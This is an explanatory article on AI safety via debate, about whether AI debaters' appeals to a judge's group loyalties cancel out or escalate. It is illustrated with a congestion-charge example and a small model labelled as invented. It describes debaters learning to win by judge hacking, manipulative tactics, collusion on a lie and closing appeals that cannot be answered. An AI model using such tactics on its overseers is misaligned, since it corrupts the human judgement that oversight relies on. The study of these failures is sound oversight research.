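# Do opposing AI debaters cancel out or escalate each other's identity appeals?

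## AI debate, its judges and identity appeals

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Debate has since become the leading protocol of its kind, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a competing one.

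AI debate is meant to address the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Developers shape most current language models with human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training may only teach the model to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A further difficulty, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe in *AI alignment is a human problem*, is that systems able to solve expert-level problems also fail in ways that people find unintuitive.

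Debate gives the judge a second expert to point out flaws in the first one's argument. People can often recognise a flaw they would never have found unaided. The criticism may also be flawed, so the criticised system replies, its opponent responds, and the exchange continues until the dispute is reduced to a question simple enough for the judge to settle.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version the moves follow a fixed order:

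1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each system's reward is its chance of winning, so one gains exactly what the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the Alaska system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to weigh only the point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than every fact about the two destinations.

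The reward is zero-sum. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks debater A, then A's reward rises with *p* and B's rises with 1 − *p*. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it and the two systems could collude on a consistent lie. Honesty therefore has to come from competition between the debaters, which depends on their central claim, left to experiment, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, a system can answer questions without debating. The hope is that practice against a capable critic will have taught it to avoid claims that a critic can refute.

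In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. In later experiments, researchers usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can measure how often the judge picks the correct answer.

Debate experiments also need a comparison without the second debater, and Michael and colleagues supplied the usual one, consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions and then chooses. The researchers assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, which makes consultancy a deliberate worst case of RLHF. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges could read as much argument per round as in a debate. When people played the experts, judges chose correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, but the researchers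 found no difference when the language model GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

According to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a judge in consultancy who sees no contrary evidence cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. The same problem ought to arise with flattery, because nobody is there to object when a consultant plays on the judge's loyalties. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to object.

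### Judges with loyalties

Irving and colleagues' theoretical analysis of debate leaves out the judge's loyalties, because it replaces the human judge with an efficient algorithm. They proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A single system that submits answers for the same algorithm to check reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. Human judges do have loyalties, and Irving and colleagues listed one of their reasons to worry about people under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" They meant belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*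 (2019), only experiments on people can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias.

Michael and colleagues designed their study to keep such biases out. They asked about science fiction stories that the judges had not read and had no political stake in, and in 91% of debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. More recent experiments have used judges who start with a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, and had them record an answer and a confidence rating before each debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed their study so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about a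 scientific or technological development. Human judges in both studies were more accurate after a debate than before it. However, people can hold a wrong belief that has nothing to do with group loyalty, such as a mistake about the history of supersonic aircraft, one of the subjects that Carro and colleagues used.

Because a debater's reward depends only on the verdict, it gets the same reward for winning by charm as for winning with evidence. It therefore has a reason to look for any loyalties the judge has. In training, it may learn to exploit the judge's errors and win without being right, which researchers call judge hacking. The risk is more than theoretical, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that presentation as well as evidence swayed human judges of AI debates.

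### A congestion charge

Suppose a city charges drivers a fee to enter its centre at busy hours. After two years the council reviews the charge and puts two questions to a pair of AI debaters. The factual question is whether the charge left poorer residents better off. The answer depends on measurable facts, such as how many of those residents drive into the centre, what they pay, whether their buses run faster and how the city spent the money. The value question is whether to keep the charge. That depends on the same facts, but also on how much weight to give some people's quicker journeys against other people's higher costs, so two residents who agree on every figure could still disagree about keeping it.

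Debater A defends the charge and debater B opposes it on both questions. One judge is an urban progressive who lives near the centre and takes the bus. Another, who reads a separate debate, is a suburban conservative who drives in to work.

### What counts as an identity appeal

An identity appeal is an argument that links an answer to a group the judge belongs to or opposes, without giving evidence for the answer. With the suburban conservative judge, debater B might use a party cue: "Every conservative on the council voted against this charge." B might also describe a threat from an out-group, a group the judge does not belong to and may dislike: "The downtown activists who wrote this charge are coming for your car next." Debater A can also appeal to her identity. It might praise her in-group: "Suburban taxpayers have more common sense than anyone in this city, and they can see that the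 charge works." Or it might present a value as shared: "We conservatives believe that people should pay for what they use." A is an AI system and belongs to no such group, so its "we" is false.

Identity appeals are ordinary campaign material. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) reports that they were central to the parties' strategies, although data on advertisements could not show whether they changed any minds. Language models can also use them on instruction. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), researchers prompted a model to persuade another with "elite cues", which indicate that leaders the other respects already support the view. To aim such an appeal, a debater needs some idea of who the judge is. Michael and colleagues let debaters see the judge's changing probabilities, and Rahman and colleagues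 let judges question either debater, which may reveal a good deal about the judge. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what their judges believed. Even without that information, a debater trained before many judges from the same population could learn what usually pleases them.

A workable test for an identity appeal is to remove the mention of the group and see what remains. Without "we conservatives", A's last sentence still contains a principle, that people should pay for what they use. A judge deciding whether to keep the charge may properly weigh that principle, because it is a relevant argument about values. The identity appeal is the suggestion that she should accept the principle because people like her do. On the factual question, the sentence is no help with or without the group, because the principle can't show what happened to poorer residents.

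A party cue consists entirely of a reference to the group, but it may still carry some information. Huber, Meyer and Wagner (2024), in *Social group appeals in party rhetoric*, argue that groups give voters a simple cue for deciding whether they support a policy. A judge who generally shares her party's priorities does learn something about the value question from how its councillors voted, but she learns much less about whether the buses ran faster.

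Some emotional appeals name no group. "Imagine your child in an ambulance, stuck in that traffic" appeals to fear, and it would probably push the progressive and the conservative in the same direction. An identity appeal tends to push them in different directions. Huber and colleagues expected a favourable mention of a group to raise support for a policy among people who like the group, and a hostile mention to lower it. In survey experiments, they found that adding group appeals to policy statements substantially changed voters' evaluations, and they also found more polarization. The remark about downtown activists might win over the suburban judge but would quite likely offend the urban one.

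Evidence can please one side without being an identity appeal. If a survey shows that bus journeys from the poorest districts became six minutes shorter, the progressive will be glad. If another shows that night-shift cleaners pay the charge more often than expected, the conservative may feel vindicated. Both findings bear on the factual question. A debater that reports only the one the judge will like is being selective, and its opponent can supply the other.

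Naming a group is not enough to make an argument an identity appeal either. On a London School of Economics blog, researchers contrast a party's pledge to cut net greenhouse emissions to zero with a pledge of free dental care for the elderly, which they count as a group appeal because it specifies who benefits. That definition suits the study of party campaigns but is too broad for judging debates, where "the charge costs suburban commuters more than it costs anyone else" may be the most relevant fact available. The congestion question is itself about poorer residents, so nobody could debate it without mentioning a group.

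These distinctions are hard to capture by counting words. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a scheme for measuring persuasive features of text, has a class of "heuristic identity appeals" with word lists that include "nation", "everyone" and "researchers found". Such counts are quick and repeatable, but they would flag debater A for citing a study and might miss the mention of the downtown activists.

### When an answer already suits the judge

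An answer is identity-congenial if it fits what the judge's group already believed or valued before the debate. For the suburban conservative, "the charge did not help poorer residents" is probably such an answer. People may defend such beliefs because these beliefs mark them as members of a group, and giving one up can lower their standing among friends and neighbours. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* calls this identity-protective cognition, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence in line with the beliefs that predominate in one's group.

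The judge's prior lean is a separate factor. It is her own tilt towards one answer before the debate begins, and researchers can measure it by asking her. Suppose the urban progressive starts 65% confident that the charge left poorer residents better off, and the suburban conservative 35%. Identity may explain those numbers, but so may a newspaper report or a morning spent in traffic. A judge's group also doesn't always determine which answer she finds congenial. A progressive who thinks of any flat fee as a tax on the low-paid could be more comfortable with debater B's side.

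If both debaters appeal to the judge's identity as a suburban conservative, their appeals may cancel. B's talk of the council vote and A's talk of paying one's way may offset each other, or each debater may expose the other's tactic, and the judge then decides on the evidence about buses and fees. The appeals may instead escalate, with each debater answering the other's appeal with a stronger one until little of the debate concerns poorer residents. Or B may start ahead because its answer already suits the judge, and win with weaker evidence than A would need, even if neither debater mentions a group. These problems can also combine, as when two debaters escalate in front of a judge who already favours one of them.

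## What "cancel out" and "escalate" mean

Suppose both debaters in the congestion-charge debate appeal to the suburban conservative's identity. Someone who says that these appeals "cancel out" could mean that their effects on her offset each other, that the debaters learn to stop making them, or that she ends up deciding on the evidence. One of these claims can be true of a debate while the others are false.

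### Net cancellation, deterrence and recovery of the merits

Net cancellation means that both sides make identity appeals whose effects on the verdict sum to zero. Suppose debater B points out that every conservative on the council voted against the charge, and the judge moves ten points towards B's answer. Debater A replies that conservatives believe people should pay for what they use, and she moves ten points back. She is as undecided as before, but has heard very little about whether poorer residents gained.

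Deterrence means that debaters stop making identity appeals because exposure, which is telling the judge that the opponent is making one, removes their benefit. B could mention the council vote, but A would answer, "That shows who dislikes the charge, not whether the buses ran faster." If B expects this answer to hurt its case more than the remark would help, B will talk about fares and incomes instead. The judge then reads neither appeals nor exposure.

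Irving and colleagues hoped for something similar with lies. They suggested that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. The argument does not automatically extend to identity appeals, because an appeal need not contain a lie. For example, it may well be true that every conservative on the council voted against the charge.

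Recovery of the merits means that the verdict depends on the evidence as much as it would have without any appeals. Suppose a new survey shows that buses from the poorest districts run no faster than before. If the survey lowers the judge's confidence in A's answer as much after a debate full of appeals as it would after a debate without them, the appeals have not made her less responsive to the evidence. She may still be wrong, because the evidence may be misleading or she may misread it.

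Deterrence normally leads to recovery, because debaters who give up appeals can argue from their evidence instead. Recovery can also happen without deterrence if the judge disregards the appeals. Net cancellation does not guarantee recovery, because appeals that offset each other still take up words that could have been used for evidence.

Escalation is a rise in the amount or intensity of identity appeals because the other side uses them or because they win. The amount rises when a debater goes from spending a tenth of its words on appeals to spending a third. The intensity rises when it goes from discussing the council vote to saying "the downtown activists are coming for your car next". A single debate can show both escalation and net cancellation, because escalation is a change in what the debaters do and net cancellation is about the effect on the verdict.

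### A small model

A small model makes these relations easier to check. It is a constructed illustration with invented numbers, and no experiment has measured them.

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

L = c + [e_A(1 − x_A) + g_A x_A] − [e_B(1 − x_B) + g_B x_B]

L measures how far everything taken together favours debater A. At L = 0 the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. At L = 1 she picks A 73% of the time and at L = 2 she picks A 88% of the time, while negative values favour B in the same way. The other symbols are:

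- c is the judge's prior lean, which is zero if she starts undecided. The urban progressive, who began 65% confident in A's answer, would have a c of about 0.6, and the suburban conservative, at 35%, about −0.6.
- x_A and x_B are the shares of their words that the debaters spend on appeals, from 0 to 1.
- e_A and e_B are what a full turn of evidence yields for each debater.
- g_A and g_B are what a full turn of appeals yields for each debater.

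Kovařík and Carey (2019) used an additive structure like this one in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, which studies a judge who updates by Bayes' rule on independent pieces of evidence. The judge's log-odds, which L represents, start at a prior value, and each piece of evidence shifts them by its own strength. If both debaters play optimally, the log-odds end at the prior plus the strongest evidence one side can present, minus the strongest the other can. Their debaters can only reveal facts, so the g terms are new here.

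The curve that turns L into a probability also has a rationale. *Inside the West Wing* (2022), an analysis of lobbying, derives a curve of this family by assuming that an arbiter sees each side's evidence with some random error.

Liu and colleagues fitted the same curve to the verdicts of 369 human judges. Their equation has a term that equals +1 when debater A uses a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, −1 when B uses one and 0 when neither does. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. From an even start, that is about 0.35 on the scale of L, much smaller than the gaps of 1 or 2 in the illustration. They gave a device to only one side at a time, so we can't tell from their study whether opposing devices cancel out.

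### Which debater appeals first

Suppose A moves a tenth of its words from evidence to appeals. It gives up a tenth of e_A and gains a tenth of g_A, so L changes by 0.1 × (g_A − e_A). The next tenth changes L by the same amount, so A should spend all its words on appeals if g_A exceeds e_A, and none if g_A is smaller. B wants L to be low and faces the same comparison between g_B and e_B. Neither debater's best choice depends on the judge's prior lean or on what the opponent does.

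When appeals work equally well for both sides, the side with the weaker evidence therefore turns to them first. Suppose e_A is 1 and e_B is 2, so that the evidence favours B's answer, that the charge did not help poorer residents. A starts appealing once the yield of appeals rises above 1, and B starts only once it rises above 2.

A similar pattern appears in models of election campaigns, although these concern attacks on an opponent rather than appeals to a group. In Skaperdas and Grofman's *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (1995), the front-runner in a two-candidate race campaigns more positively and attacks less than the opponent. In *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning* (1996), the candidate whose personal attributes seem less attractive to voters runs the more negative campaign.

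*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) compares evidence with appeals to intuition in a game where one player tried to talk another into a purchase. Messages that relied on evidence succeeded 62.4% of the time, and those that relied on intuition succeeded 44.1% of the time. The link between evidence and success was strongest for bluffs, however, so part of the advantage may come from sounding factual.

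### How the cases come out

Each case below keeps e_A at 1 and e_B at 2.

| Case | Prior lean c | Who appeals | L | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | Neither | −1 | 27% |
| Appeals yield 1.5 for both | 0 | A only | −0.5 | 38% |
| Appeals yield 2.5 for both | 0 | Both | 0 | 50% |
| Appeals yield 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B | 0 | A only | 0.5 | 62% |
| Exposure cuts the yield to 0.5 for both | 0 | Neither | −1 | 27% |
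| No appeals, judge leans towards A | 1 | Neither | 0 | 50% |

Without appeals, L is 1 − 2 = −1, and A, who has the weaker case, wins 27% of the time. This is the benchmark for whether the merits are recovered. When appeals yield 1.5 for both sides, they are worth more than A's evidence (1) but less than B's (2), so only A uses them, and A's chance of winning rises to 38%.

When appeals yield 2.5, both debaters abandon their evidence and spend all their words on appeals, where before they spent none. The appeals have therefore escalated, but they have also cancelled, because 2.5 minus 2.5 is zero. The judge does not return to picking A 27% of the time. She picks A half the time, since neither debater has given her any evidence to decide on. If appeals yielded 4 for both sides, A would still win 50%, so you could not detect a further rise in intensity from the verdicts either.

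The appeals do this damage by displacing evidence. If each debater could add a full turn of appeals to a full turn of evidence, L would be (1 + 2.5) − (2 + 2.5) = −1, and A would be back at 27%. But debates have length limits, and losing a single fact can matter a great deal. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, the judge reaches the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. If there is one more fact than turns, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose four facts settle whether poorer residents gained. An honest debater with four turns can present them all, but if it uses one turn for an appeal, the judge may never learn the fourth fact.

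Appeals can also work better for one side. If they yield 2.5 for A and only 1.5 for B, B does best by arguing only from its evidence, and A wins 62% of the time even though its case is half as strong as B's.

If exposure cuts the yield of appeals to 0.5 for both sides, neither debater has a reason to make them. A returns to 27% because both sides are deterred, and the judge's verdict again reflects the merits. Experiments are needed to find out whether exposure lowers the yield that far.

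A judge who leans towards A with c = 1 also picks A half the time when nobody makes an appeal. She picks A as often as the undecided judge who hears only appeals, so an experimenter would have to change the evidence to tell them apart. If B's evidence grew from 2 to 2.4, the leaning judge would pick A only 40% of the time, while the judge who hears only appeals would still pick A half the time.

### Why the debaters would not agree to stop

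Debaters cannot both gain by giving up identity appeals, because their reward is zero-sum. In many other arms races, both sides would gain if both stopped. For example, two shops that advertise heavily just to keep each other's customers would both save money by cutting back. When appeals yield 2.5 for both debaters, B would like to return to a debate about evidence, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. A would refuse, since its own chance would fall to 27%. B would not gain by stopping alone either, because A would then win 62% of the time.

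The harm falls on the judge, who needed B's evidence to answer the question, and on the council, which relies on her answer. The debaters' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so the damage to her verdict does not reduce their total reward.

Some theoretical results on competing persuaders are more reassuring. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) analyses persuaders who control information and have exactly opposed interests. Because any of them can reveal everything, each does as well in every equilibrium as it would under full disclosure. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts with a bias and naively treats the litigants' selected evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. The persuaders in both models can offer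 only information. If debaters can gain more from other appeals than from their evidence, they choose not to produce the evidence, and the condition for Froeb and Kobayashi's result no longer holds.

### One judge or a panel

Appeals that offset each other leave a single judge undecided, but with several judges, appeals can offset each other on average even when hardly any judge is undecided.

Suppose the urban progressive and the suburban conservative sit on one panel, neither has a prior lean, and both debaters use only appeals. With the progressive, A's appeals yield 3 and B's yield 1. With the conservative, A's yield 1 and B's yield 3. L is 2 for the progressive, who votes for A 88% of the time, and −2 for the conservative, who votes for A 12% of the time. The average is 50%, as it was for the single judge who heard equal appeals, but here each judge usually votes with their own side.

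B would not gain by going back to its evidence. The progressive would vote for A less often (73% of the time) and the conservative more often (27%), so the average would stay at 50%.

Adding judges does not solve the problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human judgments, which enough sampling can overcome, from systematic error. A split along group lines is systematic, so the majority depends on who sits on the panel. If judges vote independently, the same debate gives A a majority about 80% of the time with two progressives and one conservative, but about 20% of the time with two conservatives and one progressive. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues more generally that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that pooling votes can amplify a bias the jurors share.

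Carro and colleagues found a split of this kind hidden by an average. They instructed copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a technology, and had them judge debates. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 52% before the debates to 51% after. However, judges with the true belief improved from 91% to 93%, while judges with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. In three-judge panels, the gap widened to 97% against 4%. The beliefs came from an instruction and had no link to a group, so these figures show how an average can mislead, but they don't measure the effect of identity appeals.

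Discussion among the judges narrowed the gap to 85% versus 15%, but largely because judges in the minority switched to the majority view. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, minority judges with the correct belief switched more often than those with the false one (26% versus 18%). Mixing different models and demographic personas reversed that pattern. Human judges gained more from voting without discussion. The majority vote of human groups was correct 43% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards, which suggests that their errors were not all in the same direction.

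### What the model leaves out

In the model, a debater's tenth appeal has the same yield as its first. Real judges may tire of appeals or come to resent them, and each appeal would then yield less than the one before. Both debaters would switch to evidence once another appeal yielded no more than evidence would, so the judge would still hear some of the evidence.

Speaking order also has no effect in the model, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

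In the model, the debaters' replies also don't affect one another. A debater escalates because appeals win, not because its opponent has used them. In a real debate, A's praise of suburban taxpayers might remind the judge of her loyalties and make B's mention of the council vote more effective. If this raised the yield of B's appeals from 1.5 to 2.5, B would switch from evidence to appeals.

A debater can also reply with exposure, but this uses up words. Take the case where only A makes appeals and they yield 1.5. Suppose B spends a fifth of its words on exposure, which cuts the yield of A's appeals to 0.5. B's remaining evidence yields 1.6, so L is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, and A wins 25% of the time. A would have won 27% with evidence, so its appeals now leave it worse off. But if the same exposure took more than half of B's words, B would do better to ignore the appeals.

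Kovařík and Carey describe how a dishonest debater can use misleading arguments that take one turn to make and several to answer, stalling until the judge runs out of patience. They consider countering this with a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that it could be harder to judge than the original question.

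## Whether an opponent can expose an identity appeal

Exposure deters identity appeals only if it removes most of what they gain. The main reason to expect it to do so is Irving and colleagues' general argument that a debater who misleads the judge gives the opponent a way to win.

### The argument from 2018

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. The honest debater says that it shows a cat and points to a small rectangle containing the cat's green eye. The other, who has to argue that it shows a dog, says that the green patch is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit facts that the liar does not control, and the dispute eventually narrows to a single pixel, which the honest debater can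 reveal. When Irving and colleagues played this game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

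Dishonest debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright, and so could not correct the judge's predictable weakness. Identity appeals raise a similar problem if telling the judge about an appeal does not correct its effect on her.

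Irving and colleagues also worried that a very capable system might manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. They suggested keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take several statements and the opponent could win by pointing it out. They would also instruct judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has revealed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. Under this rule, debater A could beat B by showing that the council vote is no evidence about poorer residents, without proving anything about the buses.

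A verdict won under this rule gives the council no information about the charge, and debaters might learn to accuse each other of manipulation because accusations win. These drawbacks may be tolerable in training, where the aim is to make appeals a losing strategy, but they make the rule a poor way to decide an actual policy question.

The 2018 paper also concedes that people may be too biased to judge. If a debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, the opponent's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues supposed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and left experiments to determine whether people reach it. If people fall short, the paper suggests possible remedies, including taking a majority vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and instructing them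 to rely on what is known instead of what they believe. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm if the opposite is true.

### What exposure requires

For the argument to cover identity appeals, four premises have to hold:

1. The opponent can recognise the appeal, and the judge can see that the description is fair.
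2. The opponent has a turn left in which to name it, and gains by doing so.
3. The judge gives the appeal less weight once she has been told about it.
4. Naming the appeal does not itself work as an identity appeal.

Recognizing an identity appeal is probably the easiest of these for the opponent. "Every conservative on the council voted against this charge" is hard to miss. A phrase like "people who get up early for work" is subtler, since it may suggest a group without naming one. But the two debaters are often copies of the same model, so the opponent could have written the phrase itself, which should help it recognize the appeal. Irving and colleagues also considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Discovering an identity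 appeal this way might not be enough to refute it either, because A might know for certain that B chose its words to stir the judge's loyalties, but the judge sees only the words.

Because the reward is zero-sum, each debater has a motive to point out the other's identity appeals, but a debater that relies on such appeals itself gains less by doing so. If A teaches the suburban conservative to distrust claims about what conservatives think, she may also distrust A's own "we conservatives". The motive is strongest for a debater that has good evidence and plans to use it.

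Debaters could also lose the skill during training. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to practise on, forget how to point them out. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Deterrence of identity appeals could fail in the same way, because once the appeals disappear, neither debater practises exposing them. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues did not claim that it always does.

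### The last word

When debaters alternate, nobody can answer the final turn. Suppose A and B each get three turns on the congestion charge and A goes first. If B mentions the downtown activists in its opening, A has two turns in which to point out that the remark doesn't address poorer residents. If B waits until its last turn to say "they are coming for your car next," the judge decides without hearing a reply. Debaters may therefore respond to exposure only by saving their appeals for the end. Exposure also protects B more than A, because B can still answer anything in A's last turn.

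Irving and colleagues wanted the judge's opinion to have settled by the end of the debate. They wrote that the method is not working if each new statement still swings her to the other side at that point, and they proposed testing this by asking for her view after different statements. The test would show whether closing appeals move her, but it would not stop debaters from making them.

With simultaneous turns, the two sides are equal because both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. But if B makes an appeal in round two, A can't answer it until round three, after the judge has read it alongside A's unrelated argument from round two. In the last round neither debater can reply to the other, so both can close with an appeal that goes unanswered. Another remedy is to hold two debates, with the order reversed in the second, and ask the judge which debater did better overall. Each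 debater then has the last word once, but the judge has twice as much to read and may see two closing appeals instead of one.

A chance to reply also helps little if the other side can ignore the reply. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people stood in for AI systems and argued about physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the dishonest debater in free-form debates could often ignore questions or pretend to misunderstand them. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had dealt with, and debaters often just repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

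Under the team's revised rules, both debaters write a short argument at the same time in each round, and then both write objections to the other's argument, with a limit of 250 characters on each step. A debater must concede or challenge each objection. If it concedes, the objection becomes part of its own argument. If it challenges, the next round can be entirely about whether the objection is sound, and whoever wins the last such round wins the debate.

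Under these rules, A could object that the council vote is not evidence about poorer residents. B would have to accept this in writing or stake the debate on denying it. The gap at the end remains, because rounds are limited and nobody can answer objections made in the last one. But an appeal in the last round would have to fit into 250 characters and pass as an objection to something A had said. Barnes and colleagues designed these rules to stop evasion about physics, and did not test them on appeals to a judge's loyalties.

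### Tactics that nobody exposed

Liu and colleagues measured what a debater can gain from manipulative tactics when its opponent does not respond to them. Using four detective stories with known culprits, they had one language model accuse the culprit and another accuse the innocent character whom readers had most often suspected. Each debate had six turns, in which both sides described the case, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other.

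They then gave one side one of four tactics:

- Anchoring places information early so that later judgements stay close to it.
- The fallacy tactic uses faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- Jargon dresses the argument in technical or legal language that adds nothing to it.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer and adds another supporting reason.

The side accusing the culprit used each tactic in some debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in others. Four plain debates for comparison brought the total to 68. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six language models acting as judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the tactic and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. The result therefore overstates the effect of ordinary wordiness or jargon, but it may be a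 fair guide to the effect of a trained debater, which would also have discarded what did not work.

Each of the 369 judges read one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for choosing correctly. Overall, judges' choices shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a tactic (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only a fraction of the judges saw each tactic, so none of these estimates was statistically significant, and the study could not establish whether some tactics work better than others.

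The opponents had no chance to expose the tactics. Liu and colleagues generated the plain debate first and then rewrote only the arguments and rebuttals of the side with the tactic. The other side's turns stayed the same, so its rebuttal answered the original argument rather than the version the judge read. The 8.6 points are therefore the gain from tactics that go unexposed, and the experiment cannot show how much of this gain exposure would remove. None of the tactics concerned identity. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, because it is hard to manipulate through text alone.

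The judges' attempts to spot the tactics offer a hint about whether exposure works. After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. Only 30% correctly named the side with the tactic, and 11% identified the tactic. Those who named the right side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Each tactic appeared equally often on both sides, so a judge unaffected by the tactics should pick the manipulated side about half the time. The judges who noticed therefore voted, on average, much as if the tactic had not been there.

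The order of the questions weakens this apparent evidence that exposure works. People who had just voted against a side may have been more willing to call it the biased one. If so, their vote explains why they noticed bias, and telling a judge about a tactic might have much less effect than these figures suggest.

Speaking order affected how well the tactics worked as well as how accurate the judges were. Judges picked the side with the tactic 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Speaking last did not help in these debates, although the second player had the advantage in the digit game. A closing appeal may still be the hardest kind to expose, but Liu and colleagues' figures give no evidence that it is the most persuasive.

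Of the 242 judges who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who looked to things like motive or opportunity. This may be because careful readers prefer physical evidence. But if attention to evidence helped, a debater might do better to direct the judge to the facts than to complain about its opponent's style.

### Why naming a racial appeal might disarm it

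Researchers have tested exposure more directly in American election campaigns. Some candidates use implicit racial appeals, which refer to race subtly but recognisably, often through a picture. In 2001 the political scientist Tali Mendelberg proposed that such appeals lose their force when someone points out their racial content. In her theory, a subtle cue brings negative stereotypes about Black people into a white voter's judgement without the voter noticing. She argued that almost all white Americans also accept a norm of racial equality and reject messages that openly violate it, so voters who become aware of the racial content reject the appeal.

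Mendelberg's evidence came from the 1988 presidential race. Supporters of George Bush attacked his opponent Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over Willie Horton, a Black convicted murderer who had committed more crimes while on leave from prison. Mendelberg compared voters whom a national survey had interviewed at different points in the campaign. In the last phase, after critics had called the Horton appeal racial, racial attitudes shaped voters' views of the candidates least, and Dukakis stopped sliding in the polls. However, Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015) point out in *Countering Implicit Appeals* that the news also began to mention Horton's race openly at that time, so the change in coverage, rather than the accusation, may explain these changes.

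Two other political scientists, Gregory Huber and John Lapinski, dispute the theory. They concluded from their own survey experiments that implicit racial appeals were no more effective than explicit ones, and Mendelberg defended her account in reply. The dispute matters here because naming an implicit appeal makes it explicit, and if explicit appeals work just as well, naming one doesn't weaken it.

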